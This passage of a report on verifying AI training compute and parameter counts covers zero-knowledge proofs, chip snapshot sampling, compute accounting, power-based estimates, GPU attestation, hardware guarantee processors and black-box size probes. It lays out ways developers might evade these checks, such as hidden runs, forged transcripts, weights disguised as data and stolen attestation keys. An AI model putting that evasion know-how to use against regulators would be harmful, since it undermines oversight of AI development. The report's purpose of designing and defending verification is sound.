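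VeriLoRA proves only fine-tuning with adapters, which lets it handle models of up to 13 billion parameters. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that proving one update takes about 250 seconds on a single chip. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a similar proof that hides the training examples but also shows that the developer used only permitted data and did not skip or reorder updates. Proofs like these could eventually help a developer account for compute added after pre-training.

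*zkLLMPoT*, from October 2026, also extends to 13 billion parameters, but it belongs to the second kind. The developer and the auditor agree on a public architecture A and a scoring rule L, such as how well the model predicts the next token. The developer commits to its weights θ, and only then does the auditor choose the test text S. The developer evaluates the model and proves that

v = L(f(A, θ, S)),

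where f is the model's output and v is the claimed score. Choosing the text last prevents the developer from tuning the weights to it.

| System | Largest model | What one proof covers | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | 10.1 million parameters | one training update | 882 seconds |
| zkDL | 10 million | one training update | under 1 second |
| VeriLoRA | 13 billion | one update of an adapter | about 250 seconds |
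| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | the score on 512 tokens | 131 seconds |

The 131 seconds for *zkLLMPoT* is a sum of estimated component times, not a measured time for a complete proof. *zkLLMPoT* benchmarked the main components on one A100, an older Nvidia chip, using tables of artificial numbers with the right dimensions, and added up the results for each model. It interpolated some of the component times between measurements. The total leaves out the commitment to the weights, which takes roughly another two minutes per billion parameters, although the developer has to make it only once per model.

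The proof contains no backward pass and no weight updates, so the compute it requires does not depend on the length of the training run. For the same reason, the proof does not bound training compute. Two developers could reach the same score with very different amounts of training compute, and one of them could have distilled its model from a much larger one. The proof does support a claim about parameter count, but only because the architecture is public.

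## Chip records and cluster accounting

A proof about a recorded training run cannot show that the developer did no training elsewhere. To rule out other training, inspectors have to start with a complete list of the chips the developer could use. Every chip has a top speed, so the list puts a ceiling on the developer's training compute, whatever its records contain.

### The ceiling set by hardware

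An H100 performs at most about 989 trillion operations per second in BF16, a common 16-bit format for training, or 8.5 × 10^19 a day. A training run of 10^26 operations therefore takes at least 1.17 million H100-days. A company with 10,000 H100s would need at least about 117 days, or about 292 days at 40 per cent of peak speed.

Inspectors who want an upper bound on a cluster's computation have to assume the chips' full speed, including the higher speeds possible at lower precision. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, and a B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 at the same precision. Using 8-bit arithmetic, 10,000 B200s could reach 10^26 operations in about 26 days at full speed, or about 64 days at 40 per cent of it.

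For a small developer, the ceiling may be enough to verify the claim. A company with 1,000 H100s can perform at most 3.1 × 10^25 operations a year in BF16, or 6.2 × 10^25 at 8 bits, so it cannot have trained a model that required 10^26 operations that year. But 20,000 H100s could perform 6.2 × 10^26 operations a year in BF16, six times the threshold, though their owner may have used most of that capacity to serve customers. A larger developer therefore has to show what its chips were doing.

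### Snapshots and training transcripts

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips keep their own records. A chip's firmware, its built-in control software, would occasionally log a snapshot of the weights held in the chip's memory, or just a hash of them. Inspectors would read the logs of a random sample of chips, using a directory of who owns which chip.

The developer would have to explain every snapshot with a training transcript, which contains a run's data, settings and random seed, and copies of the weights saved during training. An inspector can load one saved copy, repeat the training up to the next copy and check that the results match. Repeating a few of these segments takes far less compute than repeating the whole run.

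The verification happens on a trusted cluster so that the inspectors never take the weights away. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspectors supply and secure the chips while the developer controls what leaves the building. A zero-knowledge proof of the declared run would make such a cluster unnecessary.

A snapshot that matches no transcript points to an undeclared run. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 H100s, each of which saves a snapshot about once a month, and secretly uses 10,000 of them for 292 days to perform 10^26 operations. Nearly all of those 10,000 chips will hold a snapshot of the secret model. The chance that a random sample of s chips misses them all is about

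0.9^s,

which is just under 1 per cent for 44 chips.

Spreading the secret run across many chips does not help the developer hide it. If all 100,000 chips spent 29 days of the year on the run, each would have about a 62 per cent chance of holding a snapshot of it, and a sample of five chips would miss the run less than 1 per cent of the time. Using few chips would hide the run better, but it would take too long, since 1,000 H100s would need eight years.

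Smaller secret runs are harder to catch, and they matter if the declared run is already close to the limit. If only 1,200 of the 100,000 chips were involved, a sample of 44 would miss them 59 per cent of the time. Inspectors would need to sample about 380 chips to reduce that to 1 per cent.

### Forged transcripts, and what has changed since 2023

A developer could understate its compute by forging a transcript that reaches the same final weights in fewer steps. The weights would have to jump somewhere, and re-running that segment would not reproduce the jump. A cleverer developer could hide the finished weights in the training data and write training code that loads them.

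Baker and colleagues would counter this by requiring the code to have the structure of ordinary training. Each step must have the form

W(i+1) = W(i) + u(g(1), …, g(i)),

where W(i) is the weights at step i and g(i) is the gradient, which is how the model's error on that step's data changes as each weight changes. The function u turns past gradients into an update, and inspectors could require it to be short, for example under 10,000 characters of code. That leaves no room in u for billions of precomputed weights. They could still be hidden in the part of the code that calculates the model's error, so inspectors would concentrate on that part.

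Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud developed the transcript idea into "proof-of-training-data" in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. The term covers any protocol that convinces a verifier which data produced a set of weights. Such a protocol could also verify how much compute the training took. One kind of check uses memorisation. A model tends to do slightly better on text it has just trained on, so each saved copy of the model should show traces of the data listed just before it in the transcript. Baker and colleagues report that, in some experiments, random hardware differences between honest runs were small compared with the signs of cheating. But the checks rely on rules of thumb, and a new attack might defeat them.

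Progress on the chip's own records has been slower. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, says that counting operations on the chip still needs research and cites a finding that no working prototype exists. The H100 has performance counters, but they are designed for debugging, and software can access them through the firmware. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose adding a secure processor to each chip so that many chips could jointly certify a limit on training compute. Baker and colleagues also consider evidence from outside the chip, which inspectors could collect without trusting the chip's maker.

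### Accounting for a declared cluster

In Baker and colleagues' framework, owners first declare their large clusters, and users declare what they ran on them. The verifier then checks that the declared work took place, that it complies with the rule, that it accounts for the clusters' time, and that no large clusters went undeclared. The developer would submit its weights, data and code only to a trusted cluster or to chips with confidential computing, which would return little more than a verdict.

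For a limit on one model's training compute C, the four checks combine into a simple sum:

C ≤ D + U + H.

D is the verified compute of the declared training run, U is the most compute the developer could have used unnoticed on declared clusters, and H is the most it could have used on undeclared ones. A cryptographic proof of the run establishes only D. Baker and colleagues point out that small violations in different places can add up to a large one, and suggest giving each check a stricter threshold than the overall rule.

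Compute accounting is the method for limiting U. Inspectors convert each verified job into chip time:

chip-hours explained = verified operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × best achievable utilisation).

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that goes into useful operations. The formula uses the highest achievable utilisation because a developer could otherwise run a job quickly, claim that it ran slowly, and use the time saved for something else.

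This caution can make an honest developer fail. Suppose 20,000 H100s run for a year at 40 per cent utilisation, spending 5 × 10^25 operations on the declared training run and the rest on other verified work. Baker and colleagues say that about 50 per cent is common for training, so the inspectors assume that rate. At 50 per cent, all the verified work would take only 80 per cent of the chip time. The chips could have performed 6.2 × 10^25 more operations in the other 20 per cent, so the upper bound on the model's training compute is 1.12 × 10^26, which is over the threshold.

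If the same chips had run at 45 per cent, U would be 3.1 × 10^25 and D + U would be 8.1 × 10^25. Every percentage point of inefficiency leaves room for 6.2 × 10^24 hidden operations on this cluster. These figures assume that hidden work would also use 16-bit numbers. At 8 bits, U would double and the bound would again be 1.12 × 10^26.

Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could help developers run jobs more efficiently, perhaps for a fee, since developers would save on electricity. Serving a model is harder to account for than training one. Utilisation ranges from under 1 per cent to around 90 per cent depending on the type of work, the hardware and the software, so inspectors need a good estimate for each kind of job.

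### Power meters and padded workloads

Inspectors could also estimate the number of operations from the chips' electricity use. The conversion depends on the number format, how much data moves in and out of memory, and the temperature. Meta saw the speed of Llama 3's training vary by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day. Repeated calculations also complicate the estimate. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give the example of a run that counts as 10^25 operations although the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. If inspectors accept such a gap, a developer can claim to have repeated calculations while using the chips for other work.

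A power reading may also fit several explanations. Baker and colleagues describe two servers. The first server's reading fits either 100 units of job A or 200 of job B, and the second's fits either 200 of A or 100 of B. The developer declares 100 units of A on the first server and 100 of B on the second, but actually did 200 of B on the first and 200 of A on the second. It can therefore produce all the declared results and still have 100 undeclared units of each job. Inspectors can prevent this by accepting only declarations that divide the jobs efficiently between the servers.

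A simpler method is to record the pattern of power use and network traffic while an approved job runs, then check that later patterns match. Scher and Thiergart think this could work if inspectors can briefly read the code while they take the first recording. Without that access, a developer could disguise training as ordinary use of a finished model, perhaps by slowing the training by 20 per cent. Ansari reports that software classifiers have identified training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on workloads designed to fool them.

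A developer can also exaggerate its legitimate work so that less time is left unexplained. It might declare the same job twice, or submit code with many calculations that it never ran. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors search for duplicates and use tools such as a compiler to find operations that have no effect. They consider adding unused operations the hardest of these tricks to detect.

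*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, proposes filling the spare time instead. The scheme would require proof that chips spent more than 95 per cent of their computation on known work, leaving less than 5 per cent for secretly generating practice attempts for reinforcement learning. On the cluster of 20,000 H100s, 5 per cent of a year's peak capacity is still 3.1 × 10^25 operations.

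### Making chips unfit for a large run

Inspectors need not account for how chips were used if those chips could not have taken part in a large training run. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into pods, each with a limited number of chips, such as 128, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones outside. Pods that train a model together must exchange large tables of gradients, whereas a pod serving a finished language model only has to receive and send text. Inspectors could check the network equipment and install cameras without seeing any code. Even at peak speed, a pod of 128 H100s could perform only 4 × 10^24 BF16 operations in a year.

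The limits would hinder legitimate services that handle images or video, and better distributed training methods could make the limits ineffective. They also do little to restrict reinforcement learning, because the model's attempts are text and would pass through the slow connection as easily as replies to customers.

### Looking for undeclared clusters

In the example where D + U is 8.1 × 10^25, the developer can prove its claim only if H is below 1.9 × 10^25. At 50 per cent utilisation, about 1,200 H100s could do that much computation in a year. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024, so a hidden cluster of that size would hold less than 0.1 per cent of one year's supply.

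Satellite images are unlikely to reveal so few chips. Because few companies make advanced chips, Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. With a full list of serial numbers, inspectors could pick chips at random and ask to see them. If 1,200 out of 2 million were missing, a sample of 1,000 would include none of them about 55 per cent of the time. For a 99 per cent chance of picking at least one, inspectors would have to ask for more than 7,000.

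A regulator checking one company has an easier task than countries checking each other, because it can look at what the company bought and rented. At $30,000 each, a price Baker and colleagues use, 1,200 H100s cost $36 million. A financial audit should show a purchase that large, though it might not if an affiliate bought the chips.

People can also reveal a hidden cluster. Meta listed 529 contributors to Llama 3, and a secret project also needs people to build and maintain its machines. Baker and colleagues propose that employees regularly visit an office secured by the verifier, where they could privately check the declarations about their own work. If every visit lasts the same time, the employer cannot tell who reported something. But a developer may need only a small, loyal team, especially as AI takes over more of the engineering.

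### How ready the methods are

Baker and colleagues group these methods into six layers, each meant to cover all four checks by itself. The layers are network taps, security features built into chips, sensors outside the chips, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. They conclude that the three layers based on people could offer some assurance with little preparation, but that a determined party could probably get around the technical layers until researchers have made substantial progress. They outline an answer to every evasion they identified, but many of the technologies involved have yet to be built or tested.

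Scher and Thiergart also judged that most of the methods in their catalogue needed years of research. They gave these estimates in November 2024:

| Method | Feasibility | Time to develop |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips during inspections | high | under 1 year |
| Keeping a registry of training transcripts | high | under 1 year |
| Limiting connections between pods | high | under 1 year |
| Compute accounting | medium | under 1 year |
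| Re-running parts of declared work | medium | 1 to 5 years |
| Secure processors that monitor chips | medium | 2 to 5 years |

The estimate for compute accounting looks optimistic, since it depends on verifying the declared work, and a way to re-run that work could take up to five years to develop. Scher and Thiergart note that inspectors could read the code instead, which requires little new technology. But a developer trying to keep its model secret would then lose much of what the other methods protect.

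Both studies assume that a government is trying to cheat. A company dealing with its own regulator usually has fewer ways to tamper with chips or silence staff, so weaker evidence may be enough. Ansari rates cloud providers' billing records as usable now because they already show chip type and hours used, but each provider's records cover only its own chips.

### Training spread over several sites or owners

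Suppose a developer trains one model at two sites, each with 5,000 H100s running for a year at 40 per cent utilisation. Each site contributes 6.2 × 10^25 operations, which is under 10^26, but the model took 1.25 × 10^26 in total. If the rule applies to the model, the counting rule is sound, but the measurement fails because nobody has added up the two records. A regulator can fix this by requiring every site that trains the model to report under the same model commitment. Cloud providers would also need a common way to identify customers, since a customer can divide its work among several providers.

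A developer that wants to stay hidden won't report a second site. Scher and Thiergart therefore doubt that inspectors can safely exempt data centres with hundreds or a few thousand chips. Including these data centres would make monitoring cost much more and extend it to many organisations that don't train large models.

A limit on cluster speed can help officials decide where to look, but it cannot bound the compute behind a model. According to Ansari, a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required reports on clusters with fast networking that were capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. A cluster just below that speed could perform 10^26 operations in under 12 days at its peak.

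Owners can also collude by taking turns training a model. One company trains it for six months and passes the weights to another, and each truthfully reports its own share. Transcripts would expose this if the second company had to show where its starting weights came from.

### Synthetic data and teacher models

When a developer uses one model to write training text for another, accurate compute accounting can still give the wrong total for the new model. The records correctly show the chips that wrote the text as running a finished model, but the counting rule determines whether those operations also count toward the new model's training. If the rule includes them, inspectors can measure them as long as the records link each batch of text to the model trained on it.

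The rule must also specify whether a distilled model's training compute includes the compute used to train its teacher. The EU excludes it, while the 2025 US entry included it in some cases. If the rule includes it and the teacher belongs to another company, inspecting the developer's own clusters is not enough. The other company would have to supply its own verified figure, perhaps as a proof that the teacher's compute was below some limit.

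### Runs that continue from earlier weights

A developer could split one large run into several smaller ones, each starting from the weights the last one produced. A law that counts only the latest run would miss the earlier training, which is a flaw in the counting rule. If the law instead counts all the training behind the final weights, inspectors need a transcript for every stage, back to the randomly generated starting weights.

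This fails for models that developers trained before anyone kept transcripts. The law may require developers to count that training, but the chips saved no snapshots, and the developer may not have kept enough data to repeat any of it. Regulators could ask developers to commit to all their existing weights on the day monitoring starts, so that nobody could later present an undeclared old model as a new one. Purchase records and cloud bills would still put an upper limit on the compute used to train those weights, but for a large developer that limit would probably be too high to prove much.

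## Trusted hardware that signs a size claim

Transcripts, power readings and purchase records are indirect evidence of what a developer's chips did. It would be simpler if the chips could produce a record of it that the developer could not forge. Chips already on sale can do this for a parameter count, but doing it for training compute would take new hardware, most of which has not been built.

### Attestation on current Nvidia GPUs

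Nvidia's confidential computing needs a CPU as well as a GPU, because a GPU does not run programs by itself. An Intel or AMD CPU with its own protected mode runs the program and passes the heavy arithmetic to the GPU.

When the machine starts, permanent code in the hardware hashes the first piece of software before running it. That piece hashes the next one, and so on. The hardware folds each hash into a running value,

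m(i) = H(m(i − 1), H(code i)),

where H is the hash function. The final value, called the measurement, changes if anyone alters any piece, and software that loads later can add to it but can't reset it.

The CPU encrypts the program's memory while the program runs. An H100 also encrypts its traffic with the CPU. Nvidia leaves the H100's memory unencrypted, since it sits in the same package as the chip, and blocks other devices from reading it. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate that encrypting the traffic between the CPU and GPU takes work equal to about 0.5 per cent of an H100's computing power, and that encrypting all traffic to the GPU's memory would take about 11 per cent. They calculated these figures from the number of operations per byte and did not measure them on a machine.

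To check the machine, a verifier sends it a random number. The CPU and the GPU each return a report containing that number and a measurement, signed with a private key built into the chip. The random number shows that the report is not a copy of an old one. Each chip also has a certificate in which its maker vouches that the chip's public key belongs to a genuine chip. The verifier checks the report against the chip's public key, the certificate against the maker's key, and the measurement against the value for the approved software.

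The signed report covers only the software present at the start. Two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, are extending it to cover training. In EQTY Lab's method, as Petrie and Aarne describe it, the hardware keys also sign a temporary key, which then signs all the code and data that the developer loads later.

### A program that counts the weights

A short public program in such an environment could sign a claim about parameter count. The regulator and the developer would both read the code and calculate its measurement. The audit would then have five steps:

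1. The developer starts the program, and the regulator checks the attestation. The report includes a public key that the program has just generated.
2. The developer loads the weights.
3. The program multiplies out the dimensions of every table in the file and adds up the results. If the total is above the limit B, it stops.
4. In the same pass, it hashes the whole file to get a value H.
5. It signs the statement "at most B parameters, hash H" and erases the weights.

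For Llama 3.1 405B and a limit of 500 billion parameters, the regulator would see only the limit and the hash. The number of layers and all the dimensions would stay secret, which is hard to do with a zero-knowledge proof of inference.

Hashing the file and counting its weights takes little compute. The 16-bit file is 812 GB, so a processor that hashes 1 GB per second would need about 14 minutes, and it can read the file in pieces. Counting involves no matrix multiplication, so the program doesn't need a GPU, and the regulator has to trust only the maker of the CPU. Ordinary code can also apply awkward counting rules. For example, counting only the non-zero weights takes one extra line.

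The program must account for how the file stores its numbers. Developers often pack eight 4-bit weights into one 32-bit entry, so a program that counted entries would find only an eighth of the weights. The signed statement should therefore include the number format, and the software that serves the model should be required to read the file in that format. The limit B should be part of the code, so that a regulator who tried other limits to narrow down the model's size would need a program with a different measurement, which the developer would notice.

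Engineers have already built more complicated audits than a signed size claim. Petrie and colleagues report a prototype, built on existing confidential computing, that tests a model without showing the weights to the evaluator or the test questions to the developer. Commercial practice is well behind this. The technology company noze reviews the field in *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* and finds that the best evidence a company can show an auditor from a production system is a log. Amazon's Bedrock service has this logging switched off by default.

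### Checking the deployed model against the same hash

The hash H links the count to the product. The serving software starts in a protected environment, hashes the weights it loads and includes the result in its report. If the result equals H, the model on that machine is the one the program counted. Scher and Thiergart suggest the same comparison to show that the deployed model is the one that was tested for safety.

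Customers can then connect using a key named in the report, so that the replies they receive come from inside the protected environment. After start-up, the only extra work is encryption, whereas FlashProve needs about 70 times as much computation as producing the reply. After updating the model, the developer can rerun the counting program on the new weights.

The serving software could still pass difficult questions to a larger model on another machine. To rule this out, the regulator has to know that the software opens no other connections, but developers guard their serving code almost as closely as their weights. A developer could run the secret code inside a small public program that loads the weights and blocks all other traffic. This would work better for a plain chatbot than for an assistant that has to search the web.

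In April 2025, according to Petrie and colleagues, confidential computing did not yet work for jobs spread over several GPUs, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would allow this. The limit matters for large models because Llama 3.1 405B does not fit in one H100's memory even at 4 bits per weight.

Developers have their own reason to adopt trusted hardware: it protects their weights from theft. noze describes a scheme that Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs published in June 2025, in which a key server releases keys only to a machine whose start-up measurements match the approved ones. Anthropic called it an early sketch. The scheme would not constrain a developer, who has the original weights and can run them anywhere, but servers built this way would already produce the measurements a regulator needs.

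### An owner with a reason to cheat

Attestation replaces trust in the developer with trust in the chip maker. *FlashProve-Next* lists what must be trusted, including the maker's root keys, its firmware, and the chip's resistance to side channels, which are leaks through things like timing or power use. Anyone who controls the root keys can certify a fake chip that signs any count. *FlashProve-Next* also points out that GPU attestation does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. A developer that serves its model on those chips could still use a suitable CPU to count the weights, but could not use Nvidia's attestation to show which weights it deployed.

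Researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on current trusted execution environments. Nvidia's white paper on the H100 lists sophisticated physical attacks as out of scope, noze reports. Petrie and Aarne write that people also sometimes find serious flaws that can be exploited without physical access.

This weakness matters more in a size audit than in ordinary business. A bank that rents a GPU fears a dishonest technician, but the cloud company has little to gain from breaking the security of its own machines. In an audit, the party with a reason to cheat owns the machine and can work on it for years. With a single stolen key, it could sign any number of false parameter counts, whereas a secret training run takes thousands of chips.

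The regulator can reduce this risk for the count itself by choosing the machine. If a developer has broken into 10 of its 1,000 servers and the regulator picks one at random on the day, the developer has a 1 per cent chance of being able to forge the result. The regulator could also bring its own server, in which case the developer would be the one worried about tampering, and the attestation would protect its weights from the regulator. The count takes about 15 minutes, so both sides could stay in the room and watch.

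None of this works as well for deployment, because the serving machines run all year in the developer's buildings. Petrie and Aarne think current environments may be good enough for domestic regulation, where a company would find it hard to hide a major effort to break them. Between states, they would use these environments only as a stopgap, combined with seals, extra sensors and intelligence work.

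For training compute, a more basic problem is that attestation is voluntary. A developer can attest one training run and do another on the same chips with ordinary software. Establishing an upper bound on training compute also requires a record of what the chips did the rest of the time.

### A second processor that watches the chip

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) are a proposal for such a permanent record. Petrie and colleagues introduce a three-part study of the idea, commissioned by ARIA, a British government research agency. Each AI chip would share a sealed enclosure with a small "guarantee processor". All data and instructions entering or leaving the chip would pass through this processor, which would sign statements about the chip's work. The processor's design would be public, which is possible because it contains none of the chip maker's valuable secrets.

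The guarantee processor should check the chip's reports independently. Petrie and Aarne propose that it repeat a random part of each calculation and compare the results. They suggest giving it enough computing power to recheck the work of one of the 192 computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, or about half a per cent of the chip's work. It could also read the chip's memory, performance counters or power use. An existing prototype uses power measurements.

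A parameter count would be easy to get from this hardware. The chip could require developers to use a software framework in which they declare the model's dimensions, and the processor would check the declaration. Petrie and Aarne also describe a version in which developers declare each operation as it happens. That would suit mixture-of-experts models, whose routing is not known in advance.

### Adding up receipts

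To track training compute, every guarantee processor attaches a signed receipt to each result it sends out, stating how many operations went into that result. If chips A, B and C contributed X, Y and Z operations to a set of weights, the processors can combine the receipts into one for X + Y + Z. They can then replace the combined receipt with a statement that the weights took fewer than L operations, and the regulator sees only that statement.

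Passing on a total would count some work twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. B reports a total of 3,000. If A adds this to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two chips performed only 3,000 operations.

Petrie and Aarne avoid this by having each processor keep a separate entry for every chip. When data arrives, its log arrives with it, and for each chip s the receiving processor sets

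L(s) = max(L(s), R(s)),

where L(s) is its own figure for that chip and R(s) is the figure in the incoming log. The compute behind any piece of data is the sum of all the entries. In the example, A ends with 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B. An entry takes 28 bytes, so the log for a million chips is about 28 MB, which is small compared with the data that chips exchange in training.

The sum counts all computation that could have influenced the weights, even repeated calculations that a legal definition might leave out, so it is mostly a safe upper bound. Petrie and Aarne note that it could miss work towards messages that a chip never sends. For example, if one chip generates practice solutions and discards them all, its operations never reach the log of the chip that holds the model. A developer subject to EU law, which counts the compute used to generate discarded synthetic data, would have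 to add those operations separately.

The larger danger is that a developer reuses weights from an earlier run. After a restart wipes the chips' memory and sets their counters to zero, the developer could load half-trained weights disguised as training data. To prevent this, an auditor could inspect the data beforehand and sign its hash. At four bytes per token, Llama 3.1's 15.6 trillion tokens take up about 62 TB. Hidden 16-bit weights for the 405B model would add about 1.3 per cent to that, and an auditor who checked 1,000 random pieces would miss them in about one in 400,000 audits. At 4 bits per weight, they would add only 0.3 per cent, and the auditor would miss them about 4 per cent of the time. Weights disguised as readable text would be harder to recognise but would take up more room.

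Petrie and Aarne also consider delaying all outside data. If the hardware stopped every run at 10^26 operations and delayed that data for three months, a developer would need at least 30 months to reach 10^27 in stages. This would slow the evasion, but the last receipt would still show only 10^26 operations for a model that took ten times as many.

Receipts would also make compute accounting fairer to honest developers, because a guarantee processor can confirm that a chip was idle and inspectors would no longer have to treat that time as possible hidden work. Petrie and colleagues would use a full set of receipts from a data centre to show that no run above a threshold took place there. But they concede that motivated people will always have some chips without guarantee processors, and receipts don't cover those chips.

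### Putting the monitor under the memory

In the 2025 workshop paper *Guaranteeable Memory*, Petrie proposes putting the monitor under the memory instead. Leading AI chips keep a model's weights in high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips next to the main processor. A small open-source chip, or chiplet, under each stack could observe the memory traffic directly. It could sign snapshots of the memory or records of the GPU's instructions, or recheck random parts of the GPU's work.

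The main advantage is that the regulator would not have to trust the GPU, since the weights have to be in memory when the model runs, whatever the GPU's firmware reports. The same chiplet could also work with several makers' processors, because they all use memory built to a common standard. Anyone trying to tamper with the chiplet would have to reach it under the stack.

However, an H100 exchanges about 3 TB per second with its memory and 128 GB per second over the link towards the wider network, so the chiplet would have to handle more than 20 times as much traffic as a monitor on that link. Trust would also shift to the few companies that make this kind of memory, and they would have to agree to include the chiplet.

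### Enclosures and supply chains

Any of these monitors is only as secure as its physical protection. An enclosure can have a fine wire mesh in its walls. Drilling through the mesh changes its electrical resistance, which triggers a circuit that deletes the signing key. Petrie and Aarne found four devices on sale, from IBM and Private Machines, that have the highest rating under the US standard for such hardware. Nobody has publicly broken them, but Petrie and Aarne think a state probably could. An enclosure for an AI chip would also have to let out much more heat than these devices do, up to 1,200 watts for a B200.

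Verification can work with an enclosure that shows when someone has opened it, even if it can't keep them out. Seals and cameras may be enough for this, provided that inspectors visit. Ansari argues for this standard over tamper-proof hardware and compares it to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. It suits compute claims well because a developer hiding a large run would have to open thousands of enclosures without leaving a trace.

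Someone could also corrupt the monitors before they reach the data centre. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose examining one in every 1,000 finished devices in detail, chosen at random. If the factory had produced 1,000 corrupted devices, this would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one. With ten corrupted devices, the chance would be only 1 per cent, and ten would be more than enough to forge parameter counts. Aarne and Petrie therefore also propose assigning devices to customers at random, so that a dishonest buyer could not arrange to receive the corrupted ones.

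Rival countries may not trust any single design, even an open one. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two blocs each supply a guarantee processor for every device, which would lock if the two processors disagreed. They guess that this might raise the extra cost from 5 per cent to 10 per cent of the chip's cost. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that a few firms own all the designs. Using two processors would address that objection, but both blocs would still have to trust the enclosure around the processors.

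### Conflicting timetables

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use slow hardware development as an argument for zero-knowledge proofs. The hardware's supporters give shorter estimates, but they are often estimating something else:

| Source | What the estimate covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart, 2024 | designing and testing one version of FlexHEG, before fitting it to existing chips | under 2 years |
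| Petrie and Aarne, 2025 | building FlexHEG into new chips and waiting for older chips to fall out of use at the frontier | 3.7 to 7.9 years |
| Ansari, 2026, citing earlier work | development by leading chip firms, then wide deployment | 5.5 to 8 years |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, 2026 | purpose-built chips, from specification to use across whole clusters | 6 to 10 years |

Petrie and Aarne get their range by adding two periods. The first, which they call a rough estimate, is one to four years to change all the leading chip designs. The second is 2.7 to 3.9 years for the previous generation to become useless for frontier development, based on how quickly new chips have outnumbered old ones. If chip production grew more slowly, the old chips would stay useful for longer. The range is measured from when a manufacturer begins serious work, so a project that started in January 2027 would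 finish between late 2030 and late 2034.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues include formal verification of the chip design and official certification, which commercial chip makers might skip, but they don't say how long each step takes. They expect an open design such as FlexHEG to take even longer, because countries would first have to agree on it. They estimate that the same project would finish between 2033 and 2037.

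The 36 months given for a zero-knowledge system cover only a proof of concept, so the fairer comparison is with Scher and Thiergart's figure of under two years for designing and testing a device. On that comparison, hardware is not slower. But on-chip compute metering still needs research, so it is unlikely to meet Petrie and Aarne's target of large-scale deployment by 2027.

A regulator in one country could avoid much of the wait by adding monitors to the clusters that developers there already own. Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising place for a monitor, because all traffic between servers passes through it and another company's card can replace it. Such a card can also read a GPU's memory directly, unless Nvidia's confidential computing, which blocks outside devices, is switched on. To use the card and confidential computing on the same machine, the regulator would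 probably need Nvidia to change its design.

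## Estimating a closed model's size through its public interface

The methods described so far need something from the developer or its suppliers, such as a proof, a log or access to the chips. But anyone with an ordinary account can estimate a closed model's size from its replies to questions. Three studies from 2026 use different methods to do this. Their estimates are rough, but a regulator can use them to check a declared parameter count without the developer's cooperation or knowledge.

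### Estimates from price and speed

Outsiders used to estimate size mainly from what a service charged and how fast it replied. To generate a token, the chips have to read all of the model's active parameters from memory, and the speed of that memory is public. Eight H100s can read about 24 TB per second. If they generate 100 tokens per second for one customer, they can read at most 240 GB per token, so the model can have at most 240 billion active parameters at 8 bits each.

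The outsider has to guess the number of chips and the precision. With 16 chips and 4-bit precision, the same speed would allow 960 billion parameters. Prices are harder to interpret because they include an unknown profit margin. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) puts the uncertainty of such estimates at a factor of two or more and proposes measuring what the model knows instead.

### Why stored facts set a minimum size

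A model can work out the answer to a sum, but it can't work out the year in which a small museum opened. It has to have stored the year somewhere in its parameters, and each parameter can hold only so much. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li measured a capacity of about 2 bits per parameter by training models on made-up facts, and Morris and colleagues later measured about 3.6. If a model stores F facts of b bits each, and a parameter holds c bits, then

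N ≥ F × b / c.

Storing a founding year takes 9 bits if there are about 500 possible years. A model that stores 10 billion such facts would need at least 22.5 billion parameters if each parameter holds 4 bits, or 45 billion if each holds 2.

These capacities are measurements, and the theoretical limit is higher. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) note in *Sanity-Checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* that an 8-bit parameter could in principle hold about 8 bits. Nobody can count everything a model knows, so a tester has to ask a sample of questions and compare the score with those of models whose size is public. The sample alone proves almost nothing about the model's size, since 1,400 founding years contain fewer than 13,000 bits and would fit in a few thousand parameters. The estimate therefore depends on the comparison with other models, and on the developer having trained the closed model in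 roughly the usual way.

### Incompressible Knowledge Probes

Li assembled 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty, set using six models of increasing size. A question belongs in the fourth tier, for example, if Qwen 3 235B answers it correctly but Qwen 3 32B does not. The easiest tier includes a question about the capital of Norway. None of the six models could answer the questions in the hardest tier, such as which country contains Tadekho Hill (Canada). Another 345 questions, spread over the harder tiers, name a computer scientist and ask for the person's field and one paper, system, institution or co-author.

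A model's score A is its share of correct answers, averaged over the seven tiers. After removing 89 questions that were ambiguous or wrong, Li scored 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters and fitted the line

A = 0.159 × log₁₀(N) + 0.242,

where N is the total parameter count in billions. A model ten times as large scores about 16 percentage points higher. The fit has an R² of 0.91, meaning that size accounts for 91 per cent of the variation in scores.

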